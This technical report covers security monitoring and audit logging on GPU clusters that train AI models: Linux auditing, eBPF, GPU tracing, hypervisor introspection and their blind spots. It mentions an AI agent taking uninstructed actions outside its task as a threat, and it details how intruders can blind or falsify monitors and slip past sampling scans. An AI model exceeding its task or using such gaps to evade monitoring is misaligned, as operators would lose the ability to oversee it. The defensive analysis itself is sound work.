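# Security monitoring and audit logging for GPU clusters that train AI

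## What is in a GPU training cluster, and who can watch it?

Security monitoring of a GPU cluster means collecting records from the machines that train artificial intelligence (AI) models and examining those records for signs of break-ins, misuse and faults. Audit logging is the part of this work that records, in time order, each action, who or what took it, and which resource it affected. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many arithmetic operations in parallel. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working together for weeks to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

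The organization that runs a cluster is its operator. Customers who run jobs on it are tenants, though some operators have no tenants and train only their own models. A verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator, that checks the operator's claims.

The calculations in this report use an invented cluster, called the example cluster, with 1,024 servers of eight GPUs each, or 8,192 GPUs in all. Some real training runs are comparable in size. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) describes a production run on more than 9,600 GPUs. Many of the hardware figures below come from a smaller real cluster, documented in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). It has 63 servers with 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and a group of companies used it to train a language model with 102 billion parameters (another word for weights).

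### One job, from submission to checkpoint

A researcher logs in to the example cluster and submits a job, which requests 1,000 servers and specifies the program to run and the location of the training data. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, holds the job in a queue until enough servers are free. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide to scientific supercomputers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places the scheduler on management servers that also keep the job logs. Ordinary users can reach the scheduler only through specific commands or a programming interface. A record of the run therefore exists before any GPU starts work, and it typically contains the account, the time and the names of the servers that the job received.

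The program then starts on all 1,000 servers. Each server has eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors, memory, disks and network cards. Each GPU in Lablup's cluster has its own 192 gigabytes of memory, which holds the model's weights and the intermediate results of the calculation.

In each training step, the GPUs read a batch of training data from shared storage, compute the model's output on it, and work backwards from the errors to calculate corrections, called gradients. To finish the step, the eight GPUs in a server exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, which carries up to 1.8 terabytes a second in the B200 generation. All the servers then combine their gradients over a separate high-speed network, and every GPU applies the same correction before the next step begins.

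That network between servers relies on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one processor read another's memory without involving either machine's operating system, as Gershon, Seelam and colleagues (2024) explain in *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*. In the GPU version, the network card takes data straight from GPU memory. On 1,024 GPUs, IBM's researchers measured 2 gigabytes a second for 8-megabyte messages with this method, against 0.2 over the ordinary internet protocol TCP. But Guo and colleagues point out that when memory access between servers bypasses the operating system's kernel, it also loses the kernel's protections.

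The volume of traffic also makes a cluster hard to monitor. Each server in Lablup's cluster has eight network ports of 400 gigabits a second, which together carry 400 gigabytes a second. Sixty-three such servers can send about 25 terabytes a second, a hundred times the 250 gigabytes a second that the cluster's storage can write. Nobody can keep a copy of that much traffic, so monitoring has to rely on counters and summaries. A firewall at the edge of the building misses most training traffic, which stays inside the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists this shift from traffic across the perimeter to traffic within it among the gaps in existing security standards.

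Because the GPUs work in lockstep, one slow or broken server can stall all the others. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster would have one every six hours. Jobs stop and restart routinely, so a restart by itself is poor evidence of an attack.

Because training jobs can be interrupted, the program periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and usually the optimizer state (the running values the training algorithm needs to continue). A failed job can then resume from the last checkpoint. The data goes from GPU memory over a separate storage network to shared disks. Lablup analysed 523 checkpoint events from a 55-day period, in which write bursts averaged 40 gigabytes a second.

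At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 102-billion-parameter model occupy 204 gigabytes. They fit on one consumer disk, and a single server in Lablup's cluster can send that much data over its RDMA ports in about half a second.

A third network, used for management, stays connected to every server throughout the job. Lablup keeps it physically separate from the RDMA and storage networks. It typically connects to each server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that administers the server independently of its operating system. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes the BMC as a source of readings on temperature, power draw and fan speed. The BMC can also switch the server off, change its firmware and control how it boots. Anyone with the BMC's password can therefore monitor the server without relying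 on its operating system, and can also take control of it.

### Three ways to rent a GPU

Who can record what on a server depends on who controls its software. In a bare-metal rental, the tenant gets the whole physical machine and installs its own operating system. Otherwise, the tenant rents a virtual machine, called the guest, which has its own operating system. The guest runs on the host, which is the physical server and the operating system or hypervisor that controls it. The hypervisor is the software that creates guests and keeps them separate.

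*Virtualization Technologies and Cloud Security* (Di Pietro and Lombardi, 2018) distinguishes three ways of giving a guest a GPU. Passthrough gives one guest permanent, direct use of a GPU. With time-sharing, the hypervisor gives guests turns on the GPU. Partitioning splits the GPU into smaller virtual ones. For rented GPUs, time-sharing and partitioning can be grouped together because both may put unrelated customers on the same chip.

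| Form of rental | Who controls the host | Who controls the guest | What the operator can usually record without the tenant's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Tenant | No guest, unless the tenant creates one | BMC readings, network switches, shared storage, the allocation of servers |
| Whole GPUs by passthrough | Operator | Tenant | All of that, plus the guest's use of processors, memory and virtual disks, but little of its traffic with the GPU |
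| Shared or partitioned GPUs | Operator | Tenant | All of that, plus how the GPU's time or memory is divided among guests |

A contract can change these usual arrangements. For instance, an operator may install its own monitoring software in a tenant's guest. A confidential virtual machine lets the operator see less, because the processor protects the guest's memory from the host and hypervisor. An operator that trains its own models controls both the host and the guest.

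Operators accept virtual machines for training because they are easy to rearrange. IBM moves servers between training and serving models within minutes. Estimates of how much virtual machines slow training differ. Gershon and colleagues found that a training job processed 140,000 words a second in a guest with passthrough and 147,000 on bare metal, with a loss of 5% or less across their tests. *MaLV-OS* (2025), which proposes a new operating-system design, reports an average loss of 13% on two machines with one to eight GPUs. Tuning may explain the difference. IBM's engineers changed settings from the firmware up to the guest's operating system, and performance was poor before they did. A tenant who finds the loss too high has a reason to rent bare metal, where the operator has no hypervisor from which to monitor the job.

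On bare metal, a tenant with full access to a server can also plant malicious code in the firmware that starts it, and that code can remain after the rental ends. Guo and Tomlinson note that it can survive a wiped disk and a reinstalled operating system. On shared GPUs, one tenant may read data another left in GPU memory if the operator does not clear it between users. A specification from the European standards body ETSI, TS 104 033, calls for isolation between users of shared accelerators and for logs protected from alteration or deletion, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026).

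Large training runs generally use whole GPUs, because another tenant who slowed one GPU would slow the thousands of others in the run. Bare metal and passthrough therefore matter most for monitoring these runs.

### NIST's four zones

NIST Special Publication 800-239, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, sorts the parts of an AI data center into four zones adapted from the 2024 guide for supercomputers.

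- The computing zone contains the servers, the GPUs and the fast links between them.
- The data storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and finished models.
- The access zone is where users and administrators log in, where data enters and leaves, and where requests to finished models arrive.
- The management zone contains the scheduler and the systems for configuration, identity, auditing and monitoring.

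The management zone is responsible for monitoring, logging, anomaly detection and compliance checks. Guo and Tomlinson consider these duties heavier than in a scientific supercomputer because AI data centers have more varied users, share more data with outsiders and face more regulation. A security operations center, the team that watches for attacks and responds to them, typically handles all four. The management zone collects the output of sensors at every layer of the cluster, especially those on the machines that transfer data in and out. In the 2024 guide, it also stores the logs of the whole system and runs the servers that process them and alert administrators.

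That concentration has a weakness. Guo and colleagues warn that in some configurations, an intruder who gains full administrator rights on one compute server effectively has them everywhere. In a cluster set up that way, the intruder can also reach the logs.

The draft's most demanding recommendations concern training data. It calls for automated, real-time logging wherever data is touched, and for custody records that trace data from its arrival to its influence on the weights, all without slowing training, but it describes no method for doing this. The draft also states that established standards for AI data center security are lacking. It is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, so an operator could not use it as a specification for its logs.

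The NIST document by Guo and Tomlinson is also still a draft. NIST's web page dates it 27 July 2026 and lists a comment deadline of 25 September, and no later version appears to have come out by early October 2026.

### Telemetry, audit logs and audit trails

Three kinds of record come out of these zones, and people often use the words for them loosely.

Telemetry is a stream of measurements. For example, a server's BMC might report its power draw every ten seconds as 5.6 kilowatts, then 5.7, then 5.6. Lablup's operators collected 751 such metrics. Telemetry shows how hard a machine is working, but it usually does not identify the person responsible for the work.

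An audit log records who did what, and when. When an account reads a checkpoint file at 02:14, for example, the storage system adds an entry with the account, the action, the file and the time. NVIDIA's driver also writes a numbered error when a GPU loses its connection to the server, but that isn't an audit record because it includes a time and an event but no actor.

An audit trail is a set of linked records that an investigator can use to reconstruct a sequence of events. Suppose the same account had logged in from an unfamiliar address at 01:50, started a small job at 02:05, and begun sending 204 gigabytes out of the cluster at 02:20. Each entry could be innocent, but together with the file access at 02:14 they look like theft. Linking the records depends on details such as synchronized clocks and account names that match across systems.

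They also depend on different parties showing each other their records. In an example Lablup gives from ordinary operations, storage slowed down when a job ran on 60 servers, though tests on two to four servers had shown no problem. The five organizations involved found the cause only by sharing one monitoring system. Nobody had recorded the speed of individual training steps on that cluster, so operators noticed slow servers only when they compared whole sessions afterwards. NIST may extend SP 800-92, its general guide to log management, to cover AI telemetry and forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

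### Five problems for the records

What the records need to contain depends on what somebody wants to find in them. Five problems matter here.

1. Theft of weights. An outsider or an employee copies a checkpoint. The file is small beside the cluster's normal traffic, and there are several ways to reach it. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine able to attach itself to the shared file system would have complete control of the data there.

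2. Hijacked computing power. Somebody runs their own jobs on GPUs that another party is paying for. One server of the example cluster is less than 0.1% of its capacity, so a modest theft disappears easily in the totals.

3. Sabotage by an insider. An employee with valid credentials corrupts the training data, the code or a checkpoint. The log entries show an authorized person doing authorized things. Faulty chips complicate the matter, since they can produce wrong results without any error message, and a damaged model is then no proof of malice.

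4. An AI agent acting outside its task. Agents are AI systems that carry out actions by themselves, such as running programs, and Guo and Tomlinson count them among the possible insiders. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with two other US agencies, defines the event as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Uninstructed means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to do it. If an attacker slipped the agent a hidden command, the primary cause is an ordinary attack, and the records have to be good enough to tell the two apart.

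5. A training run that the operator conceals. The operator trains a model that it has not declared, or uses more computation on a declared one than it admits. The job in the example cluster left 24 servers free. An operator could describe them as spares and train something on their 192 GPUs.

The operator is the defender against weight theft, hijacking of computing power, sabotage by an insider and agents that stray. It wants complete records and worries mainly that an intruder will reach them first. When the concern is a concealed training run, the operator is the suspect, and an outside verifier needs the records.

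NIST's draft does not list a concealed run among its threats. It describes a three-way trust problem, in which tenants, model owners and operators each need protection from the others, but the concern there is stolen data and malicious code. The closest it comes to addressing a concealed run is recommending that data centers produce continuous monitoring and compliance results, partly for "users, operators, and exporters". Those results would still come from the operator, who runs the scheduler, holds the BMC passwords and stores the logs.

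## What can software inside the virtual machine record?

The operating system inside the virtual machine starts the training job's programs, opens their files and sets up their network connections. An ordinary program can't read a disk or reach another machine by itself. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can log the call and the account that made it.

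Training servers generally run Linux, which has two main ways to record system activity. The older is the audit subsystem, which is built into the kernel. The newer is eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel after the kernel has checked that they are safe.

### Linux auditing

An administrator gives the audit subsystem a list of rules. Each rule names one or more system calls and can narrow the match by user, file, file type or result. According to the manual page *auditctl(8)*, the kernel fills in the details when a matching call begins and writes the record when the call ends, so the record includes the outcome. A background program called auditd collects the records and saves them to disk.

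For example, this rule records every attempt to open a file in the `/data` directory for reading. The rule ends with a label that an investigator can search for later.

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/data -F perm=r -k training-data
```

Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* explains the four records that a similar rule produced when a user tried to display a protected configuration file. All four had the same time stamp and serial number. The first contained the system call, its result (permission denied), the process and its parent, the program's path and several user IDs. The others contained the working directory, the file's path and permissions, and the full command line. One of the user IDs, the login ID, stays the same when somebody switches accounts. The log can therefore still identify an administrator who logs in under her own name and then becomes root, the account with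 full rights.

On a cluster, a scheduler that starts jobs through a background service may leave the login ID unset. *audit.rules(7)*, the manual page on writing rules, gives −1 as the value for a process without a login. Without a login ID, the investigator needs the scheduler's log to connect the process to a person.

The log also leaves out read and write calls on files, which would overwhelm it. File rules instead match the kind of access a program requests when it opens a file. An investigator can see that a process opened a checkpoint for reading, but not whether it read one page or all 204 gigabytes. A directory rule doesn't cover separate file systems mounted below that directory unless the administrator extends it. Clusters commonly attach their shared storage this way, so a rule that looks complete could miss every training file. Programs that use io_uring, a newer Linux interface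 for submitting batches of requests, need separate rules.

### eBPF programs

An eBPF program attaches to a chosen point in the kernel and runs whenever execution reaches that point. The kernel first verifies that the program will finish and will stay within its permitted memory. The program's author decides which fields it records, typically the process, the user, the executable's name and the container (an isolated group of processes that shares the guest's kernel). There are several places to attach one:

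- Tracepoints are fixed places in the kernel, including the start and end of each system call.
- Kernel probes can go on almost any function in the kernel, but those functions may change between versions.
- User probes go on functions in ordinary programs and libraries, such as NVIDIA's.
- Security hooks are the places where the kernel asks its security modules whether to allow an action.

Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, prefer the security hooks. If an eBPF program runs last among the security checks, it records only operations that the other checks have allowed, whereas the alternatives need a second attachment to record the result. By then, the kernel has also made its own copy of the arguments. But a monitor at the start of a system call can record a harmless file name that the process replaces before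 the kernel acts on it.

Security hooks can also be limited to one container, which reduces the monitoring work on a server that runs other software beside the training job. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers in a test that started programs repeatedly. Monitoring only one of them used 0.45% extra processor time, while recording both and discarding the unneeded records afterwards used 1.66%.

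### What recording costs

Published overheads range from almost nothing to an eightfold slowdown, largely because the tests recorded very different amounts. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich tested heavy recording of 80 system calls, including every read and write. *Ellipsis* (2022) timed a single call, and *APTSHIELD* (2021) ran a general benchmark with auditd on and off. Houssel and colleagues used eBPF to record one kind of event at a time.

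| Method | Workload | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| auditd, 80 calls | Starting a small program repeatedly | About 5 times slower | Sekar and colleagues |
| auditd, 80 calls | File activity like a mail server's | About 8 times slower | Sekar and colleagues |
| auditd, one call | Asking for a process's number | Just under 100 microseconds at most; 1 or less if the rules exclude the call | *Ellipsis* |
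| auditd | UnixBench, a general benchmark | Score about 0.3% lower | *APTSHIELD* |
| eBPF security hook | 50,000 program starts | 1.13% more processor time | Houssel and colleagues |
| eBPF security hook | Creating 50,000 files | 7.27% more processor time | Houssel and colleagues |
| eAudit, an eBPF tool, 80 calls | The two tests in the first two rows | 4–5% more processor time | Sekar and colleagues |

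None of these tests involved training a model. The overhead for training is probably near the low end of the range, because the GPUs do most of the work and, as explained below, the program needs few system calls to direct them. At 100 microseconds each, 10,000 audited calls during startup would add only a second to a run of several weeks. Reading the training data could add more overhead if the data consists of many small files.

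Lost records are a bigger concern than speed for some tools. In the mail-server test, Tracee and Tetragon, two eBPF tools, dropped about 90% of records. Sekar and colleagues report no losses for their own tool, eAudit. Houssel and colleagues tested eAudit separately and also found no losses, though they measured a higher overhead of 12% in their file test.

The audit subsystem counts the records it loses when its queue overflows. An administrator can set it to crash the server when it fails to record something, and the manual page suggests this setting for secure environments. But a crash can stall the whole training job, so an operator has good reason to accept some losses and check the count.

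Heavy recording also takes a lot of storage. Sekar and colleagues estimate over 400 gigabytes a day per server, even if average activity is a tenth of the benchmark's. For the example cluster's 1,024 servers, that is more than 400 terabytes a day. For comparison, NVIDIA's *Enhancing Anomaly Detection in Linux Audit Logs with AI* mentions a server that produced 100 million log lines in a month, or about 39 a second.

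### A PyTorch job starts

Suppose a researcher starts a training job in a guest with eight GPUs. The job uses PyTorch, a common library for training models, and runs one process per GPU. The administrator has written rules for program starts, network connections, device files, and the data and checkpoint directories. The log for one process might contain the following entries (the times and names are invented).

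| Time | System call | Main contents of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | `execve`, which starts a program | Command line `python train.py --config run7.yaml`, path of the Python program, process and parent numbers, user ID |
| 09:00:08 | `connect` | Network address of the server that coordinates the job |
| 09:00:09 | `openat` | Path of a GPU's device file, its device number, read and write access |
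| 09:00:15 | `openat` | `/data/shard-0412`, read access |
| 09:12:40 | `openat` | `/data/shard-0413`, read access |
| 09:30:00 | `openat` | `/checkpoints/run7/step-200`, write access |

The first record links the job to an account and a settings file. It includes the script's name but not its contents, so it would look the same if an insider had altered `train.py` beforehand. The alteration would be logged only if another rule covered the code directory.

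The connection at 09:00:08 is one of the few network events in the log, because once the servers have found each other, they exchange gradients by RDMA, which bypasses the kernel.

The first sign that a process uses a GPU is that it opens the GPU's device file. Linux represents hardware as special files, and Red Hat's guide describes a field that holds their device numbers. If a process opens a GPU's device file but never accesses the training data, it may be someone else's job, such as cryptocurrency mining, or an engineer's test. The command line and parent process help distinguish the two.

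### Why the log goes quiet

Between the log entries for the data file at 09:12:40 and the checkpoint at 09:30:00, the GPU may have carried out many thousands of operations, and the log contains none of them. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) explains why. NVIDIA's driver has one part in the kernel and another inside the user's process, and most of the driver's work happens in the user's process.

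1. During setup, the process asks the kernel to map some of the GPU's control registers into the process's own memory. This is a system call, and an audit rule can record it.
2. For each batch of work, the driver inside the process writes commands into a buffer.
3. It adds the buffer's address and length to a queue.
4. It writes to a register called the doorbell, and the GPU fetches the commands and executes them.

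Everything after the first step is an ordinary write to memory. The process doesn't need the kernel for this, so there is no system call to record. This design avoids the delay of switching into the kernel for each batch. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, likewise reports that the driver inside the process contacts the kernel mainly during setup and cleanup, and hardly at all to transfer data or start work.

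Yan and colleagues captured every command by modifying the kernel driver and setting the processor to interrupt the program at each write to the doorbell. They then read the buffer before letting the program continue. They built this to study the driver, and it is unlikely to be used for a training run that lasts weeks because it pauses the program at every submission.

### Tracing the GPU's work

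A more practical approach is to record calls to CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which PyTorch uses the GPU. A user probe on the CUDA library can log each call's time, process and arguments, such as the size of a copy. If a process copied hundreds of gigabytes out of GPU memory when no checkpoint was due, an investigator would want to know why.

A probe adds little time to each call. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) measured 397 nanoseconds for a new kind of probe, 26% faster than a standard user probe, so the standard one takes roughly half a microsecond. At 10,000 calls a second, the standard probe would take up about 0.5% of a process's time. However, a program can avoid the library. Yan and colleagues sent their own copy commands to the GPU without using CUDA, and a probe on the library would have missed them.

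GPU profilers go further and record what the GPU did with each request. They rely on CUPTI, NVIDIA's interface for profiling tools. As *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) describes, the record of a call on the processor and the record of the resulting work on the GPU share an identifying number. An analyst can use it to match a line of activity in PyTorch to a GPU function, with its start and end times and the way it divided its work among the GPU's threads. (The guest can also read the GPU's power draw and utilization through NVIDIA's NVML library, but those readings don't identify single operations.)

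Engineers designed these profilers for short sessions, and running them continuously can generate too much data, slow training or make it fail. *Flare* (2025) reports that PyTorch's own profiler wrote 5.5 gigabytes for each training step of a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs. In tests for *ARGUS* (2026), leaving the same profiler on lengthened each step by 20–44%, and the job eventually ran out of memory. With Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's profiler, training on eight GPUs produced invalid numbers at the tenth step, and training on 32 GPUs hung.

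How much tracing slows a job also depends on how long each GPU function takes. *Argus* (2026), a separate project with almost the same name, found that full recording added 10.5% to the running time of a 22-microsecond function but only 0.25% to that of a 540-microsecond one. Large models tend to spend more time in long functions, so tracing tends to slow them less.

Profilers can also interfere with each other. If Nsight Systems and PyTorch's profiler run in the same process, the second one writes an empty file with no error message. An engineer who starts a profiler to investigate a slow job could therefore switch off a security tool that uses the same interface, without the engineer or the security team noticing.

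Newer tools reduce overhead by recording less. ARGUS kept its overhead below 2% in the tests reported in its paper. Alibaba has run the tool described in *SysOM-AI* (2026) on more than 80,000 GPUs for over a year. At its normal setting, it takes about ten samples a second. In a test with two GPUs, it slowed training by 0.33%, which is within measurement noise. It still collects about 400 tebibytes a day, or about 5 gibibytes per GPU. The tool described in *Herschel* (2026), built for servers that run finished models, typically records for 30 seconds at a time.

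Sampling suits some of the five security problems better than others. If the software records for 30 seconds every ten minutes, it would catch a hijacked GPU that mines cryptocurrency for hours in many of its samples. It would have about a 5% chance of catching someone copying the weights if the copy takes half a second.

Researchers have also started to run eBPF programs on the GPU itself. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *gpu_ext* that an eBPF program on the server can follow the driver's commands but can't observe what happens inside the chip. Their system inserts checked eBPF code into the functions the GPU runs, where it can record memory accesses and how work is spread over the chip. It requires an extended version of NVIDIA's kernel driver. They built it to improve performance, and nobody appears to have tested it as a security monitor on a large training run.

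### The training program's own log

All of these tools record operations, but not what the researcher was trying to train. The training program's own log usually records that. At the start, it lists the configuration, such as the model's size, the data sources, the batch size and the code version. During the run, it adds a line every few steps with the step number, the position in the training data and the loss, a measure of the model's error that should fall as training proceeds. It also records when and where the program saves checkpoints.

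This log is tiny compared with a profile. If a step takes ten seconds and each line has 200 characters, a day's log is under 2 megabytes. An operator can easily keep it for years.

An investigator can compare the training program's log with the audit log. Suppose the training program reports saving one checkpoint at 09:30, but the audit log shows that a second process opened the new file for reading at 09:31. That read might be a backup or a theft. A sudden rise in the loss just after the program reaches a particular data file could point to corrupted data, though a faulty chip could have the same effect. The audit log may show who last opened that data file for writing.

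There is some evidence that such messages help diagnose ordinary faults. Over six months at Alibaba, SysOM-AI recorded 2,649 diagnostic events and identified 1,454 of them as software problems by matching log messages against known patterns. The median diagnosis of these problems took one minute, compared with 30 minutes for network problems. But nobody was trying to hide these faults. The researcher's own code writes the training log as ordinary text, so anyone who can edit that code can make it print a false configuration or loss.

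### Who controls the guest's kernel

The audit log is harder to falsify than the training program's messages, but it depends on the guest's kernel. An intruder who becomes root can stop auditd, remove eBPF programs, edit the saved files and insert their own messages into the audit log. An administrator can lock the audit rules until the next restart, and the kernel will then refuse any change and record the attempt. This stops a careless intruder, but one who can load code into the kernel can change the code that enforces the lock.

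The usual way to stop an intruder from deleting records is to send each one immediately to a separate machine. The intruder then has to break into that machine too to erase the evidence of how they got in. Slack's *syscall auditing at scale* describes how the company forwards audit events off the server as they occur. A reference design in NVIDIA's *Security* likewise sends applications' audit logs to a central security system. This only works if the two machines have different administrator accounts, which is not the case in clusters where full rights on one server give full rights on all of them.

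Even immediate forwarding has a short delay, because records wait in the server's memory before they are sent. When Sekar and colleagues stopped their benchmarks at random moments, auditd still had about 80,000 records waiting. They put the delay at up to about a second for the tools they tested, which is long enough for an automated attack to break in and erase the records of the break-in. eAudit reduced the backlog to several hundred records, or about a millisecond of delay, and it sends the most important records first. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) adds cryptographic protection within eBPF, which makes later changes to a record detectable.

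Forwarding preserves what the kernel recorded before the intruder took control. If the intruder logged in at 01:50 and became root at 02:05, the receiving machine should still have the login and most of the steps that led to root. Records from after 02:05 may be incomplete or false. The receiving machine can raise an alarm if a server stops sending, but an intruder who knows this can keep sending harmless records.

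The tenant of a rented virtual machine has root access from the start. Even if the operator's monitoring software runs inside the virtual machine, the tenant controls the kernel beneath it and can decide what that software records. Forwarding the logs gives the operator a prompt copy, but only of what the tenant allowed the software to record.

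## What can the host and hypervisor see from outside the virtual machine?

Even when a tenant controls everything inside its guest, the operator can read the guest's memory from outside, because that memory is in the operator's server and the hypervisor controls which parts of the server's memory each guest gets. Security researchers call this introspection, and it doesn't rely on the guest's kernel.

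*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) proposed monitoring a virtual machine, or guest, from the hypervisor beneath it. Monitoring software inside a machine can observe in detail what happens there, but an intruder who takes over the machine can disable it. Monitoring equipment on the network is harder to attack, but it can only examine traffic. A monitor in the hypervisor avoids both problems, because code in the guest normally can't reach the hypervisor, but the hypervisor can read all of the guest's memory and its processor registers. It can also intervene when the guest attempts certain operations, such as writing to a protected part of memory.

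### From raw bytes to a list of processes

Memory read from outside the virtual machine is just bytes, with nothing to show which belong to the kernel, which belong to PyTorch and which are unused. Another obstacle is that programs in the guest use virtual addresses, which the guest's page tables translate into what the guest treats as physical addresses. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) explains that these aren't the real physical addresses, so they must be translated again.

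To list the processes in a Linux guest, a monitor typically works like this:

1. It reads the processor register that holds the location of the guest kernel's page tables.
2. It follows those tables to translate the virtual address of a process record into a guest physical address.
3. It uses the hypervisor's tables to translate that into a real address in the server's memory.
4. It reads the record and picks out the fields it needs, such as the process number and name. Their positions differ between kernel versions, so the monitor needs a description of the exact kernel that the guest runs.
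5. It finds the address of the next process record in the current one, and repeats the work until it is back at the start of the list.

Suppose the monitor finds the bytes `A4 1F 00 00` where the process number should be and `70 79 74 68 6F 6E` where the name should be. These bytes represent process 8100, named "python". With the wrong kernel description, the monitor would read different bytes and get nonsense. The hypervisor has the data but lacks the guest kernel's information about what the data means, a problem researchers call the semantic gap.

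Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, bridged the gap with a tool that engineers used to examine crashed Linux kernels, which could already interpret the kernel's records. They ran real attack software in a small guest on a laptop and tried several checks:

- One compared the process list in memory with the output of the guest's own `ps` command. If the two differed, somebody was probably hiding a process. This worked well against rootkits, which alter the operating system to hide an intruder.
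- Another searched all of memory for byte patterns from known attack tools. It sometimes found a tool before anybody had run it, while it was still downloading. At first it also raised false alarms, because a pattern as short as "adore" (the name of a rootkit) could appear in memory for innocent reasons.
- A third made the kernel's code and its table of system calls read-only from the hypervisor. It blocked every kernel backdoor in the tests.

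The third check helps against an intruder who loads code into the kernel to defeat locked audit rules. It caused no measurable slowdown, because an uncompromised kernel doesn't normally write to those parts of memory. Recording every system call in a similar way could slow the guest significantly, since the hypervisor would have to interrupt it each time. The operator still needs a log from inside the guest for a detailed history of who opened which file.

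An intruder can also exploit assumptions built into the monitor. One known trick is to make the kernel use a second system call table while the monitor keeps checking the first. Another is to link the process list into a loop, so that a carelessly written monitor never finishes reading it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore treated everything they read from the guest as potentially hostile. They also had to assume that the hypervisor was secure, since an intruder who broke into it could defeat the monitoring.

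### Google's scans

Google Cloud offers introspection as a commercial service, Virtual Machine Threat Detection, which runs in the company's hypervisor and first looked for cryptocurrency mining. Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, published at the service's launch, cited a Google report in which attackers had used 86% of compromised cloud machines for mining.

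Google Cloud's documentation describes three kinds of scan.

| What the service examines | How often | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in guest memory | When the guest is created, then every 30 minutes | Matches with known mining software |
| The guest's kernel | When the guest is created, then every 30 minutes | Altered kernel code or read-only data, system call handlers in unexpected places, hidden processes |
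| Temporary copies of the guest's disks | At least daily | Files that match known malware |

The scans don't pause the guest or use its processor time. The service looks for hidden processes by comparing two of the kernel's lists. A process that is waiting for processor time but missing from the main process list is suspicious, because an intruder may have removed it from that list to hide it.

The 30-minute interval is suited to detecting mining, which is profitable only if it runs for a long time. A process that runs for ten minutes has about a one-in-three chance of being in memory during a scan. Scans will almost certainly miss a process that copies a checkpoint in a few seconds, though they may catch a rootkit that the thief leaves behind.

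The documentation excludes several kinds of machine:

- The service can't scan confidential virtual machines at all. Peacock adds that Google never processes their memory in this service.
- It doesn't support guests on Arm processors. NVIDIA's Grace and Vera processors, which accompany the GPUs in many of its newer systems, are Arm designs.
- It checks for rootkits only on Linux, and its detection of mining software on Windows is limited.
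- It can't scan disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages. A tenant that takes extra care with its checkpoints may therefore lose the malware scan.

The documentation doesn't mention GPUs. Mining software that uses a GPU still needs a program on the CPU to direct it, and the service might recognize that program. The service would have more trouble detecting a thief who trains a model on somebody else's GPUs, because the thief would probably use PyTorch, like the legitimate tenant, and PyTorch doesn't match any malware signature.

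### What the host can record about a GPU

When an operator gives a guest a whole GPU by passthrough, the host does most of its work before the guest starts. It disconnects its own driver from the GPU and makes the GPU's control registers available to the guest. It also programs the IOMMU, a hardware unit that translates the memory addresses devices use and blocks the GPU from accessing memory outside the guest. Hashimoto and colleagues describe how this lets a guest use a physical device directly.

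After setup, the host has little part in the GPU's work. The training process's commands to the GPU bypass the guest's kernel, and with passthrough they normally bypass the hypervisor too. The host also can't learn much about individual transfers from the IOMMU's settings, because it usually gives the GPU access to all of the guest's memory at the start.

If the operator instead divides a GPU among several guests, the host keeps its own driver for the physical GPU. The host uses this driver to create virtual GPUs and allocate GPU time and memory, so it can record how much each guest receives.

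| | Whole GPU by passthrough | GPU shared through the hypervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Which guest has which GPU, and when | Which guest has which virtual GPU, when, and how large it is |
| Resets | Resets of the GPU when guests start and stop | Resets of the physical GPU, and often of virtual ones |
| Memory mappings | The server memory that the GPU may access | The same, plus the amount of GPU memory each guest has |
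| Power | Readings through the BMC | The same, plus readings through the host's GPU driver |
| GPU time | Not available from the host's driver | Usually each guest's share |
| GPU commands | Not recorded | Mostly not recorded |
| Contents of GPU memory | Not recorded | Not recorded in normal monitoring |

The last two rows are similar because virtual GPUs usually let guests submit routine work directly to the GPU, for speed. An operator that shares a GPU learns more about how much each guest uses it, but still can't tell whether a guest is training a language model or rendering a film. However, if the host's software moves a running guest to another server, it must copy the virtual GPU's memory, and the operator could obtain the contents from that copy.

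A third arrangement would reveal much more. *The Greater The Power, The More Dangerous The Abuse* (Pitropakis, Lyvas and Lambrinoudakis, 2022) mentions API remoting, in which software in the guest forwards its GPU calls to the host. The host runs them on the real GPU and could log each one, along with the data that passes through. But forwarding every call takes time, so people who train large models are unlikely to use this arrangement.

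In principle, introspection could recover some GPU commands even with passthrough, if the command buffers are in the guest's ordinary memory. The monitor would have to find the buffers, interpret NVIDIA's format and read each one before the driver reused the space. The hypervisor could also intercept every write to the GPU's doorbell register, but this would interrupt the job at each submission. Neither method seems practical for a run of several weeks.

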